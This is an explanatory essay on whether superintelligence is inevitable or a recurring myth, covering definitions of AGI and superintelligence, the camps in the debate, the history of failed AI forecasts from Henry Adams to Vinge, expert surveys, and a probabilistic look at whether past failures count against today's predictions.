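# Is superintelligence inevitable, or a recurring myth?

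## What do people mean when they call superintelligence inevitable, or a myth?

Superintelligence is hypothetical artificial intelligence (AI) that would greatly exceed the best humans in virtually all cognitive work. In October 2026, the journalist Kevin Roose published *The AGI Chronicles*, a history of the race to build it. According to *Is the Superintelligence Debate Over?* (Bacharach, 2026), Roose argues in the book that machines will soon surpass us. A month earlier, the computer scientist Cal Newport had taken the opposite side in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm* (Newport, 2026), writing that nobody knows how to create such machines, or even whether they are possible.

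The two positions conflict less directly than they seem to, because "surpass us", "inevitable" and "fairy tale" can each mean several things, and some of those meanings are compatible.

### Superhuman skill, AGI and superintelligence

Machines have long beaten people at single tasks, such as arithmetic. AlphaFold, a Google DeepMind system, predicts the three-dimensional shape of a protein from its amino acid sequence, and *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) rates it above the most capable scientists at that task. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023) predicts that AlphaZero, the same company's chess program, would win a hundred games before losing one in a match against all the world's grandmasters at once, with a day for each move. These systems are superhuman only at particular tasks, and none of them could do an unrelated one such as booking a train ticket.

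Artificial general intelligence (AGI), called "human-level AI" in older texts, is a system that matches humans across roughly the full range of cognitive tasks. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) traces the term to a 1997 paper by Mark Gubrud and to Shane Legg, later a co-founder of DeepMind, who coined it independently in 2001. It is difficult to say which humans the system has to match. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) uses the median human on most cognitive tasks, while *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) uses a well-educated adult. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* proposes a test that would make either standard more concrete. It divides cognition into ten faculties, from perception and memory to social cognition, and compares the system on each with a representative sample of adults who have finished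 secondary school. A system that beat the sample's median on all ten would be a fair candidate for AGI.

Hendrycks and colleagues went further and scored individual models. They divided human ability into ten parts of their own choosing, weighted them equally, and gave OpenAI's GPT-4, from 2023, 27% and GPT-5, from 2025, 57%. Newer models have since overtaken both, but the scores still show how uneven a model's abilities can be. GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and none for storing new long-term memories. An average can hide such a gap, and Hendrycks and colleagues warn that a system scoring 90% overall with no lasting memory would have a kind of amnesia.

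Whether current systems qualify as AGI can depend on the definition. In *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, Aguilera Briones (2026) tested the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many tasks against rival families of definitions, using sources from 2024 and 2025. The claim held only under definitions that count task performance. It failed under those that require a full human profile of abilities or efficiency in learning new skills, and was undecided under those based on whether machines replace paid labour. The individual verdicts are open to dispute because one person did all the scoring, but it is harder to dispute that the choice of definition matters, since these definitions measure different quantities.

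The standard definition of superintelligence comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 wording Hendrycks and colleagues repeat: an AI that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest. Genewein and colleagues set a more concrete standard. On virtually any problem, a superintelligence would reliably do better in a year or less than tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts, about the size of a whole research field, would do by working on it for ten years with the technology of 2010. The experts are limited to 2010 technology because otherwise they could build a superintelligence first and give it the problem. AlphaFold does not meet this standard, and neither would a machine that only equalled human experts in every field.

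General-purpose models have made it harder to distinguish superhuman skill from AGI. Genewein and colleagues list recent feats, including AI runs that produced hundreds of mathematical manuscripts in one batch and another that translated a 500,000-line program into a different programming language in under two weeks. They expect the first AGI to be superhuman at many things because present models already are.

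Popular usage adds to the confusion. The publisher of *The AGI Chronicles* (2026) describes AGI on NetGalley as a computer system "capable of outdoing humans at almost anything", which is close to what Bostrom means by superintelligence. A prediction of "AGI by 2030" might therefore refer to a machine as capable as the median adult, or to one more capable than everyone.

The definition does not include unlimited power either. Genewein and colleagues point out that physics and the inherent difficulty of some computations would still limit a superintelligence, and that it might never cure ageing or restore the climate. A superintelligence could exist without being godlike, although Newport's jibe about "summoning a digital God" is a fair criticism of some enthusiasts.

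### Four claims that people run together

Someone who calls superintelligence inevitable may mean that it is possible, that it is likely by a certain date, that somebody will build it whatever anyone else does, or that current methods will lead to it. These claims need different evidence, and many people accept one while rejecting another.

The easiest claims to separate are that superintelligence is possible and that it will arrive by a certain date. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* concerns AGI rather than superintelligence, and its title rules out only an early arrival, as very unlikely. A reader could accept that and still expect transformative AGI by 2143. Genewein and colleagues think it unlikely that machine intelligence would stall near the human level, so they accept that superintelligence is possible, but they give no date and allow that current methods may reach their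 limits by the end of the decade.

An event can also be likely without being unavoidable. Any forecast of a date includes a guess about what people will choose to do. A forecaster who gives superintelligence an 80% chance by 2040 should have set aside some of the other 20% for treaties, wars and investors who lose patience. Calling it inevitable implies that no such choice could stop it. *Keep the Future Human* (2023) rejects that view. Its subtitle urges humanity to "close the gates" to AGI and superintelligence, which makes sense only if they are possible and can still be prevented. According to The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?*, the AI researchers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares hold that the leading companies are trying to build AI smarter than humans at everything, and that success would end life on Earth. The title of their book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone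 Dies*, leaves open whether anyone will build it.

Someone can be certain of the outcome without caring how it comes about. In 1983, the computer scientist and novelist Vernor Vinge declared that a technological "singularity", a runaway transformation beyond human control, was coming. He wrote that the process that would produce it could not yet be predicted, and that this was "not important". *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) retells the episode and adds that such certainty can reinforce itself, because competitors who believe AGI is coming regardless have a strong reason to race for it.

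Newport, by contrast, mainly objects to the method. He argues that enlarging today's language models will not be nearly enough. Many proponents could concede this, because enlarging AGI systems is only one of four routes to superintelligence that Genewein and colleagues discuss. The others are new paradigms, large collectives of AI systems, and AI that improves AI. If Newport is right about language models, superintelligence is much less likely to arrive early, but that doesn't settle whether it is possible.

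### How developers train and test a model

The claim about current methods is mostly about large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Such a model is a calculation with billions of adjustable numbers. Developers run text through it, much of it from the internet, and the model predicts each next word. After each batch of predictions, an automatic procedure adjusts the numbers slightly to make the right words more probable. The model's abilities come from a vast number of these adjustments, and nobody programs in the rules of grammar or the capital of France. Models' errors tend to fall in a regular way as developers use more data and build larger models, a pattern researchers summarise in formulas called scaling laws.

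This first stage produces a model that continues text. Developers then refine it for particular uses in a stage called post-training. They show it examples of good answers. They also use reinforcement learning, in which they give the model tasks with checkable results, such as mathematics problems or software that has to run, and adjust it towards the attempts that score well. According to heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, a news account of that year's International AI Safety Report, efforts to improve models increasingly focus on post-training.

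Researchers test what a model can do with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks for scoring and comparing AI systems. As with any exam, the scores can mislead if the questions were seen in advance. Hendrycks and colleagues say that AI companies sometimes inflate their results by training on material very like the test, and they advise examiners to reword the questions. Burnell and colleagues want private questions, outside auditors, a mix of tasks that people find easy and hard, and a human sample that takes the same test with the same tools. They also find few good tests of attention, learning, social cognition or a system's knowledge of its own thinking.

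Even a clean result covers only the tasks in the set. If a model solves 90% of those problems, it takes a further argument to conclude that it can do a mathematician's job, and another to conclude from that that it is generally intelligent, so two people can agree on every score and still disagree about AGI.

### Three senses of "myth"

In everyday speech, a myth is a false belief. The word can also mean a story that people keep retelling because it meets a need, or one that serves the interests of those who tell it. Only the first meaning implies that the prediction of superintelligence is wrong.

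Newport's argument is more careful than the "fairy tale" of the title, which sounds like that charge: if nobody knows whether superintelligence is possible, then nobody knows that it is impossible either. Newport also dismisses the idea of self-improving machines as a trope that futurists have peddled since the 1960s, but repetition alone doesn't show that the idea is false.

The best-known example of a story that seems to answer a need comes from the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who expects human and machine intelligence to merge in the 2040s and calls this our "destiny". When a documentary maker asked him whether God exists, he replied "Not yet". Fisher and Severini cite several critics who see religion in this. Even if these critics are right about the motive, longing for something is poor evidence either that it will happen or that it won't. Alchemists longed for centuries to turn one element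 into another, for reasons that had little to do with evidence. Physicists did it in the twentieth century, by means no alchemist had imagined and at too high a cost to profit from the gold.

Likewise, having an interest in a claim doesn't make it false. *The Compulsory Imaginary* (2026) examines how company leaders write about AGI, and quotes a phrase from a 2024 essay by Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI: "the path to the Intelligence Age". The word "path" suggests that the destination already exists, whether or not anyone chooses to go there. That suggestion is useful to a company that needs other people's money to get there. But a mining company also has good reason to talk up its gold, and sometimes it does have gold. Aguilera Briones argues that a definition of AGI proposed by a party that profits from the verdict is "not thereby false", though it has lost some of its standing as a public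 measure. The sensible response is to give the speaker's word less weight and look harder at the evidence. The same applies to sceptics, who have needs and interests too.

### Transformationalists and skeptics

Fisher and Severini, two political scientists at Georgetown University, sort participants in the debate by what they expect and how certain they are. *Transformationalists* believe that AI could soon reach AGI and so change society profoundly. Strong transformationalists treat this as inevitable. Kurzweil is the main example, and Fisher and Severini also include Altman, who has called the coming future "unstoppable", and Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI. Bostrom represents the weak version, which holds that a transformation is likely if present trends continue and superintelligence proves technically feasible, but that neither condition is guaranteed.

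*Skeptics* doubt that AI can or will live up to such expectations. Weak skeptics forecast the distant future but reach a different conclusion. Theodore Modis, a long-standing opponent of Kurzweil, also fits curves to the history of technology, but he chooses S-curves, which look exponential at first and then level off. Strong skeptics distrust long-range forecasting itself. The philosopher Margaret Boden thought it deserved little attention while present AI faced so many obstacles, and the economist Daron Acemoglu limited an estimate of AI's effects to ten years.

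Fisher and Severini also count the philosophers John Searle and Colin McGinn as strong skeptics, on the ground that intelligence may be inherently biological. The grouping is awkward because Boden and Acemoglu decline to predict, whereas an argument from biology, if it works, supports a very confident prediction. The argument also may not rule out superintelligence, since a machine that outperformed whole research fields would qualify under definitions based only on performance, even if it understood nothing in the philosophical sense.

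Underneath the labels Fisher and Severini find three questions:

- Is non-biological intelligence possible, and could we recognise it?
- How far ahead does it make sense to predict technology?
- Will innovation accelerate, keep a steady pace or stagnate?

They describe the last question as a contest between new ideas and new bottlenecks, in which progress snowballs if the ideas come faster and stalls if the bottlenecks do. They think that none of the three questions can be settled by scientific proof, and that a transformationalist needs a favourable answer to all three.

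They are right that this is a heavy burden for anyone who claims superintelligence is certain, but they overstate it for someone who claims only that it is likely. Researchers can measure AI progress over a few years and check how accurate people's predictions were, even if no measurement can settle what will happen over the next century. Superintelligence also doesn't require endless exponential growth. Modis could be right that growth follows an S-curve, and Kurzweil could still be right that machines will surpass us, if the curve levels off far enough above human intelligence.

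"Proponent" and "sceptic" describe views on superintelligence itself. A proponent thinks it is likely or certain, whether they hope for it or dread it, so Kurzweil and Yudkowsky are both proponents. A sceptic doubts that it is possible, near, or useful to forecast. Most of the people Fisher and Severini call transformationalists are proponents, with the strong ones considering superintelligence certain and the weak ones likely. Most of those they call skeptics are also sceptics in this sense. The categories don't match exactly because Fisher and Severini ask whether AGI will transform society, which it could do without leading to superintelligence. For example, an economist who expects machines to take over most office work and then stop improving is a transformationalist in their scheme but a sceptic about superintelligence.

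## What did earlier generations predict about superhuman machines?

### Henry Adams and the coal curve

Forecasts of runaway progress are older than the computer. Fisher and Severini trace them to the American historian Henry Adams, who noted in *A Law of Acceleration* (1904) that the world's coal output had roughly doubled every ten years between 1840 and 1900. He treated this rate as a conservative estimate for other kinds of power, and concluded that every American alive in 2000 "would know how to control unlimited power". Americans in 2000 had far more power than their great-grandparents, but their supply was still limited.

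Five years later, Adams calculated when human thought would reach its limit. In *The Rule of Phase Applied to History* (1909), he divided history into phases and made the length of each, in years, the square root of the length of the one before. He gave the "mechanical" phase, which began with Galileo and Descartes, 300 years, ending in 1900. An "electric" phase of about 17.5 years would follow, and then an "ethereal" phase of about four, which would bring thought "to the limit of its possibilities in the year 1921". If the mechanical phase lasted another century, the date became about 2025. The last two phases last 20 to 25 years in total on either assumption, so the predicted date depends almost entirely on the year chosen for the end of the mechanical phase.

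Adams was writing about human thought rather than machines, and he allowed that it might come to a standstill, so his date of 1921 doesn't count as a failed prediction about AI. But later forecasters used much the same method of measuring a trend in one thing and extending it to the intellect.

### Search, chess and the first forecasts

In 1957, the economist and AI pioneer Herbert Simon gave a talk written with his colleague Allen Newell. Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) reprints much of it. Simon predicted that within ten years a computer would be the world chess champion, prove an important new mathematical theorem and write music that critics admired, and most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs. He added that machines would handle the whole range of problems open to the human mind "in a visible future",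 but gave no date for this.

Simon based his prediction on a handful of working programs. He, Newell and J. C. Shaw had written one that found proofs of theorems. Others played a fair game of checkers, learned to tell the letter A from the letter O, or designed small electric motors to order. Simon admitted that successful examples were "still very few".

The chess and theorem programs worked by search. A chess program lists its legal moves, then the replies to each, then the answers to those replies, and picks the line that ends best. With about 30 moves available at each turn, looking three moves ahead for both players means considering about 700 million positions. The program therefore needs heuristics, or rules of thumb, to discard most lines without examining them. Many early researchers thought that intelligence in general worked like this. Luke Muehlhauser, who studied old AI forecasts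 for the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-making body, quotes a recollection that these researchers believed anyone who understood great chess would have "penetrated to the core of human intellectual behavior" (Muehlhauser, 2016).

The chess prediction came true in 1997, thirty years late, when IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov. Deep Blue could only play chess, so its win also refuted the theory behind the prediction. Computers now prove new theorems, as the AI-written manuscripts that Genewein and colleagues describe show, but they were not doing important mathematics by 1967. Psychology never became a branch of programming. The music prediction is hard to judge because Simon didn't say which critics would have to approve.

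In his most famous line, Simon wrote in 1960 that machines would be capable "within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do". Muehlhauser found that the line comes from a passage about the division of labour. Simon expected people to keep working in the jobs where machines had the smallest advantage, including rough manual work, some kinds of problem solving and services that depend on meeting face to face. Muehlhauser doubts that Simon was predicting human-level AI at all. Critics usually quote the line without this context, as Popular Science's *The End Is A.I.* does.

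The context only partly excuses the forecast. People can keep a comparative advantage even over a machine that does everything better, just as a lawyer who types faster than anyone else in the office still gains by hiring a typist. In *There Was No 'First AI Winter'*, published in Communications of the ACM, the historian Thomas Haigh also quotes a blunter statement Simon made in 1960. Simon wrote that in "much less than 25 years" it would be technically possible to replace "any and all human functions in organizations" with machines, but this was still not possible by 1985.

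### Good's four dates and Minsky's three quotations

The British mathematician I. J. Good predicted that machines would outdo people and then design even better machines. He gave at least four estimates of when they would arrive, and Muehlhauser collected the quotes.

| Year of forecast | Good's wording | Dates it implies |
|---|---|---|
| 1959 | "20 years multiplied or divided by 1 1/2" | 1972 to 1989 |
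| 1962 | "my guess of when all this will come to pass is 1978" | 1978 |
| 1965 | "more probable than not" within the twentieth century | By 2000 |
| 1970 | "c. 1994 ± 10" | 1984 to 2004 |

In 1962, Good reasoned that the main problem was building a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. After that, a machine with a baby's potential would mostly be a matter of money, and a "baby Newton" would cost only slightly more. He put the price at about $500 million, give or take a factor of ten. By 1965, in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, he was looking to a theory of the brain for the design. He adapted the theory from the psychologist Donald Hebb, who had suggested that groups of neurons act together as units of thought.

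All four deadlines passed without an ultraintelligent machine. To his credit, Good revised his forecasts, but his expected wait grew from 20 years in 1959, when his central estimate was 1979, to 24 years in 1970, when it was 1994.

Marvin Minsky, who co-founded the AI laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), said in 1961 that machines "may surpass us in general intelligence" within "our lifetime". He was 33 at the time, and he died in 2016 without seeing it happen. In 1967, he wrote more confidently that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved" within a generation. He pointed to programs that learned games, did non-numerical mathematics and dealt with some ordinary language. If a generation is thirty years, his prediction was due by 1997, when the best evidence for his view was a chess computer.

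Minsky probably never said the line that critics most like to quote from him. In November 1970, *Life* magazine reported that he expected "a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being" in three to eight years. Minsky denied it in a long rebuttal soon afterwards, and later called the quotation "made up". Muehlhauser gives good reasons to believe him. The reporter, Brad Darrach, called Alan Turing "Ronald" and misspelt the name of Shakey, the robot he was writing about. Darrach imagined Shakey exploring the moon for months, when it could barely get down a straight corridor. Bert Raphael, a researcher who had spent time with Darrach, said that many of the article's quotations were imaginary or out of context. Minsky later said he had agreed with his colleague John McCarthy that an intelligent machine might take anywhere from four to four hundred years, although Muehlhauser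 found no record of Minsky saying so before 1981. *Popular Science* repeats the three-to-eight-year forecast without mentioning the denial.

Muehlhauser still places the peak of hype about human-level AI between 1956 and 1973. Good's dates and Minsky's 1967 forecast are genuine, although the distorted quotations make those years look sillier than they were. The roboticist Hans Moravec recalled that McCarthy had founded Stanford's AI project in 1963 to build "a fully intelligent machine in a decade".

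### The early sceptics and the 1972 poll

Many researchers never shared this optimism. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, suggested in 1961 that translation and pattern recognition might need a new type of computer, in which no single component had a simple, describable job. The neural networks inside today's language models fit that description fairly well, although they needed a new kind of program more than a new kind of machine. When Minsky offered bets at the same panel discussion on what an existing IBM computer could do if somebody programmed it properly, John Pierce of Bell Labs replied, "how long do we have to wait?"

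Some sceptics were right for poor reasons. The librarian Mortimer Taube argued in 1961 that machine intelligence was incompatible with Gödel's incompleteness theorem, a result about the limits of formal proof. As Muehlhauser points out, Taube never seems to have explained why the theorem would rule out intelligence in machines but not in brains.

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus made a much better case. In "Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence", a 1965 report for the RAND Corporation, he argued that AI's successes at the time were not early steps towards general intelligence, because people rely on skills and a sense of what matters that nobody can write down as explicit rules. In some histories of AI, he appears as an ill-informed outsider whom researchers rightly ignored. Muehlhauser expected to agree with them, but after reading the report he concluded that Dreyfus's criticisms of 1960s methods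 were largely correct, for roughly the right reasons, and that the few researchers who replied often misrepresented those criticisms.

Dreyfus overstated his case. He often wrote that something was impossible for a "digital computer" when, as other passages make clear, he meant a computer running the hand-coded symbolic programs of the time. The narrower claim has held up well, but language models are a counterexample to the broader one, since they run on digital computers and handle ordinary language fluently. They learned to do this from examples rather than rules of grammar, roughly as someone who accepted only the narrower claim might have expected.

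Even near the peak of the hype, specialists were divided about when computers would reach adult human intelligence. The British AI researcher Donald Michie reported a 1972 poll of 67 British and American computer scientists working in or close to AI. According to Muehlhauser, 27% said within 20 years, 32% said in 20 to 50 years, and 42% said later. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) gives different percentages, but they add up to only 62 and look like numbers of respondents, which would give nearly the same shares.

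The most optimistic group's deadline passed in 1992, and the middle group's passed in 2022. Even GPT-4, released a year later, fell far short of Hendrycks and colleagues' standard for AGI. The largest group was therefore right, and the field as a whole was less wrong than Simon and Minsky were.

### Was there an AI winter in the 1970s?

By the early 1970s, researchers were running into the limits of search. Those who analysed the central problems of planning, game playing and reasoning found that most were "NP-complete" or worse, meaning that the computing time of every known method grew explosively with the size of the problem. Programs that did well on small examples became too slow on large ones. The most admired program of the period, Terry Winograd's SHRDLU, could discuss a simulated table of coloured blocks in good English. Winograd later said that he had carefully scripted its famous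 dialogue, and that the program was never reliable, even when discussing the blocks.

An AI winter is a period when funding and interest fall after promises go unmet. Many accounts date the first to 1973, when the mathematician James Lighthill wrote a damning report for Britain's Science Research Council. The British government then ended support for AI research at all but two universities. In the United States, ARPA, the Pentagon research agency that had funded much of the early work, also cut back.

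Historians disagree about when and why early optimism about AI faded, and Muehlhauser compares several of their accounts. One leading textbook puts the "dose of reality" as early as 1966, when an official committee found no prospect of useful machine translation and the American government cancelled funding for the research. The AI researcher Nils Nilsson, by contrast, described 1975 to 1985 as "boomtimes".

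Haigh denies that there was an AI winter in the 1970s. Membership of the main American society for AI researchers rose from 1,241 in 1973 to 3,500 in mid-1978, when the winter was supposedly at its worst. He adds that the Science Research Council commissioned Lighthill's report specifically to justify withdrawing money from Michie's laboratory in Edinburgh. The American cuts were due in large part to a 1973 law that barred ARPA from funding research with no direct military use. Congress was worried about the military's influence over universities, not about broken promises in AI.

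Membership figures measure interest rather than money, so they can't show that the leading laboratories escaped funding cuts. But they do make it hard to describe the decade as a general collapse. Researchers did lose confidence that human-level AI would arrive soon. Muehlhauser's sources agree that by the mid-1970s, if not before, most researchers had realised how hard it would be. In 1977, McCarthy said that it needed "1.7 Einsteins and 0.3 of the Manhattan Project", with the Einsteins coming first.

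### Expert systems and the Fifth Generation

Researchers concluded that a program needs knowledge more than clever reasoning. Haigh's *How the AI Boom Went Bust*, in Communications of the ACM, describes the "expert systems" that resulted. To build one, a knowledge engineer interviewed a specialist, such as a doctor, and turned the answers into rules of the form "if these symptoms, then suspect that infection". A separate program chained the rules together to reach a conclusion. When the conclusion was wrong, the engineer traced the chain back, consulted the specialist and corrected the faulty rule. Edward Feigenbaum, the method's leading advocate, claimed that a few hundred rules could match a professional's judgement.

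The computer manufacturer DEC used the best-known commercial example, XCON, to work out which parts each customer's computer needed. XCON began with 480 rules, and DEC said that it and a related system saved the company more than $40 million a year. In 1981, Japan announced the Fifth Generation project, a ten-year plan to build intelligent computers, and Feigenbaum persuaded many Americans that it threatened their industry. The United States and Britain responded with large programmes of their own. The AI industry grew from a few million dollars in 1980 to billions in 1988.

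Critics often count the expert systems boom as a second failed prediction of thinking machines. Muehlhauser thinks the boom was mainly about useful commercial software for narrow tasks. He points to a collection of published forecasts that contains only three individual predictions of human-level AI between 1971 and 1992, none of which relied on expert systems. Even a 1982 *Fortune* article that opened by comparing machine intelligence to the Industrial Revolution went on to warn that researchers had exaggerated before.

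In the mid-1980s, Doug Lenat began a grander project, a system called Cyc that would be given enough everyday knowledge to learn the rest by reading books and newspapers. He estimated that encoding that initial knowledge by hand would take about 2,000 years of human labour. Cyc has since grown to 30 million rules, but it never succeeded as Lenat had hoped, perhaps because nobody could build a single consistent store of everything people know.

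Most expert systems failed because they cost too much to maintain. They didn't learn, so somebody had to rewrite the rules whenever products or procedures changed. By 1989, DEC employed 59 technical staff to maintain its systems. Few companies could afford that for software that was meant to save on experts.

Some researchers saw the crash coming. At a conference in 1984, Drew McDermott of Yale described a "worst case scenario" in which the Pentagon's self-driving vehicles failed, Japan's project went nowhere, the start-ups closed and researchers renamed their work to get funding. He said some people called this the "AI Winter". By the end of the decade it was happening much as he had described. A slump of about two decades followed, which Haigh considers the only real AI winter. The slump proved the sales forecasts for expert systems wrong, but we can learn little from it about predictions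 of human-level AI, since hardly anybody had made one.

### Hardware matched to the brain

The three exceptions in Muehlhauser's collection, two by Moravec and one by the AI scientist David Waltz, were based instead on estimating the human brain's computing power and extending the trend in computer power until machines caught up.

Vernor Vinge relied on the same trend in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993). "Within thirty years," he wrote, "we will have the technological means to create superhuman intelligence." Knowing that AI enthusiasts had been making similar predictions for thirty years, he added that he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030. The thirty years ended in 2023 without a superintelligence, so the first prediction failed unless one reads "means" very generously. As of December 2026, the wider range has four years left.

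These forecasts were weakest in their estimates of the brain's computing power. Vinge described a 1992 workshop at which a minority thought the largest computers were within a factor of a thousand of the brain. Most participants accepted Moravec's view that hardware would catch up in ten to forty years. Another minority suspected that single neurons did far more computing than people assumed, so the gap might be a factor of ten billion. If computers double in power every two years, they would match the brain in about 2012 on the low estimate and about 2058 on the high one. Hardware alone wouldn't be enough, and Vinge expected the software to take "lots of false starts". He also described more clearly than most forecasters of the period what would happen if he was wrong. Hardware progress would start to level off in the early 2000s, and nothing would ever "wake up".

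Kurzweil extended the trend from computer chips to technology as a whole. He expected machines to match and then exceed human intelligence by 2029, and humans to merge with them in the 2040s. Neither date has arrived, so his forecasts can't be judged yet.

Many people besides Vinge and Kurzweil made forecasts, but Muehlhauser found that about 70% of the 65 individual forecasts in the collection came from three groups: the earliest AI scientists, a close-knit set of futurists who emerged in the 1990s, and people whom one blogger interviewed in 2011 and 2012. The futurists shared mailing lists and often knew one another, so similar dates from several of them were much weaker evidence than the same number of independent estimates.

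The sceptics of this period made mistakes too. *Popular Science* dismissed the singularity when Vinge's two deadlines were still nine and sixteen years away. It quoted the technologist and novelist Ramez Naam, who said that researchers were "just building better and better specialized systems" and were not moving towards general AI at all. That was true of Deep Blue, but general-purpose language models have since proved him wrong.

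### Asking the experts in 2012 and 2013

Expert opinion in these years depended heavily on which experts were asked. At a 2006 conference marking fifty years of AI, the organisers asked when machines would be able to simulate every aspect of human intelligence. Of the 123 people who answered, 41% said it would take more than fifty years and 41% said never.

In 2012 and 2013, Müller and Bostrom asked four groups when machines would be able to "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human", an easier target than superhuman ability. The median respondent gave this a 10% chance by 2022, a 50% chance by 2040 and a 90% chance by 2075. Respondents also thought it 75% likely that, within thirty years of reaching this level, machines would greatly surpass every human in most professions.

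These figures have a selection problem. Only 170 of the 549 people invited replied, and 72 of those who replied had attended conferences on AGI, where nearly all the attendees believed in the idea. Of the people invited from those conferences, 65% replied, compared with 29% of the hundred most-cited AI researchers and 10% of a Greek professional association. Müller and Bostrom followed up with 28 people who hadn't replied, but only three responded, far too few to show whether the people who didn't reply disagreed with those who did.

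The bias seems to have affected forecasts of human-level AI less than forecasts of superintelligence. The AGI group's median date for a 50% chance of human-level AI was 2040, and the most-cited researchers' was 2050. But the AGI group gave superintelligence a 90% chance of following within thirty years, while the most-cited researchers gave it 50%. The AGI enthusiasts' answers therefore raised the overall figure considerably, to 75%.

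Dreyfus, who had been a keynote speaker at another of the conferences, refused to take part. He called the questionnaire biased and a waste of time, and said that talk of imminent superintelligence showed "no understanding of the failure of all work in AI". He was right that a survey like this would attract believers. But the revival of neural networks was already under way and would soon make "failure" a poor summary of the field. The respondents hadn't foreseen how important neural networks would be either. When Müller and Bostrom asked which approaches would contribute most to human-level AI, 48% chose cognitive science and 40% chose neural networks.

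## Do past failures count against today's predictions?

Sceptics often argue from this history, and the argument is short enough to set out in full:

- Every prediction of human-level AI that has come due has failed.
- Today's predictions are more of the same.
- So today's predictions will probably fail as well.

Muehlhauser had met a version of this argument before starting to collect old forecasts. The argument is inductive, so its conclusion is only probable even if both premises are true. Its probability depends on how many separate failures there have been and how closely today's predictions resemble them.

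### The record of predictions

*How We're Predicting AI* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) is the best-known attempt to measure the record of AI predictions. Researchers at the Singularity Institute, which worked on the risks of advanced AI, had collected 257 predictions about AI from literature published since 1950. Of these, 95 gave a date for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each to a single year, taking the midpoint if the forecaster gave a range.

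Predicted dates for human-level AI often differed by fifty years, but waits of 16 to 25 years were especially common. Of the 62 predictions that Armstrong and Sotala classed as expert, 21 (34%) fell in that range, as did 13 of the 33 they classed as non-expert (39%). The 15 predictions that had already failed showed much the same pattern. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that experts did no better than anyone else, and that recent predictions might well suffer from the same errors as the old ones.

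They also tested a popular jibe, that people predict AI will arrive near the end of their own lives, just in time to save them from death. They could estimate the forecaster's life expectancy for 55 predictions, and only 12 of those (22%) fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death. In the *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*, a later edit of the same data by the research project AI Impacts, the correlation between a forecaster's age and the predicted wait is −0.017, practically zero. If the jibe were true, older forecasters would have predicted much shorter waits.

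The comparison between experts and non-experts was invalid. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, traced the error to a misread spreadsheet column, and Armstrong and Sotala agreed. The column recorded how people had arrived at their predicted dates. Its label "expert authority" apparently covered dates that rested on expert judgement without further reasons, so experts who gave reasons were counted as "non-experts". Kurzweil, Good and Moravec each appear in both groups, which makes it less surprising that the groups looked alike.

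Armstrong then regrouped the predictions by the forecaster's field. AGI researchers placed human-level AI 10 to 25 years ahead in 54% of their predictions, futurists in 47%, other AI researchers in 27%, and everyone else in 13%. These groups are small, and the differences may reflect enthusiasm more than knowledge. Still, the preference for a wait of about twenty years remains after the correction, at least among people with a professional interest in the subject.

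AI Impacts also cut the 95 dated predictions to 65, mainly by removing duplicates, survey results, repeated predictions by the same person within ten years, and entries that weren't about general AI. The median date under Armstrong and Sotala's method of assigning dates stayed at 2030, so about half the predictions in the corrected set are not yet due. Every prediction that has come due has failed, but those predictions came only from the forecasters who gave earlier dates.

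### Do the failed predictions resemble the rest?

Armstrong and Sotala found that the failed predictions had the same pattern as the whole collection, and they thought this was damning. AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* points out a mistake in this inference. Suppose that forecasters in 1980, 1990 and 2000 had each divided their predictions equally between ten, twenty and thirty years ahead. By the end of 2010, all three groups' ten-year predictions would have failed, but only two groups' twenty-year predictions and one group's thirty-year predictions. The failed predictions would have shorter timelines on average than the full set, even though forecasters' habits hadn't changed. If the two sets actually match, later forecasters probably made fewer long-range predictions than earlier ones.

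It is better to compare old predictions directly with new ones. AI Impacts found that predictions made before and after 2000 gave similar waits until the predicted date, with differences small enough to be due to chance. The six made before 1980 were more optimistic, all giving waits shorter than the overall median of 30 years, which would happen by chance less than 2% of the time.

The similarity of the predicted waits since then is some evidence against the forecasters. People who were tracking real progress should have predicted a shorter wait as the years went by, or a longer one if they had found the problem harder than they thought. But predicting the same wait each time can also be reasonable. Someone rolling two dice until they get a double six should always expect to need another 36 rolls on average, however many have already failed.

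The collection is also a skewed sample of what people believed. AI Impacts' *Publication biases toward shorter predictions* argues that people tend to state beliefs that they think others don't hold, so someone who expects AI soon is more likely to say so in public. Surveys do give later dates than public statements, although the difference in medians appears to be less than a decade. A computer scientist in 1965 who expected human-level AI in 2100 had little reason to say so, and that prediction would not have failed yet.

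### A worked example

Laplace's rule of succession is a simple way to estimate the chance of success from a record of past trials:

chance of success = (successes + 1) / (trials + 2)

The plain success rate, 0 out of 15, would imply that success is impossible, but no run of failures can show that. Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022) explains the extra numbers as two imaginary trials, one success and one failure, which represent the knowledge that either result can happen.

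If each of the 15 failed predictions counts as a trial, as the sceptic's argument from past failures assumes, the next one has a 1/17 chance of coming true, or about 6%.

But the forecaster may also have evidence. Suppose this evidence is ten times more likely to appear if the prediction is true than if it is false. The odds were 1 to 16, and the evidence raises them to 10 to 16, a probability of about 38%. The factor of ten is only illustrative, and nobody has measured the real one. A factor of two would give 11%, and a factor of 100 would give 86%.

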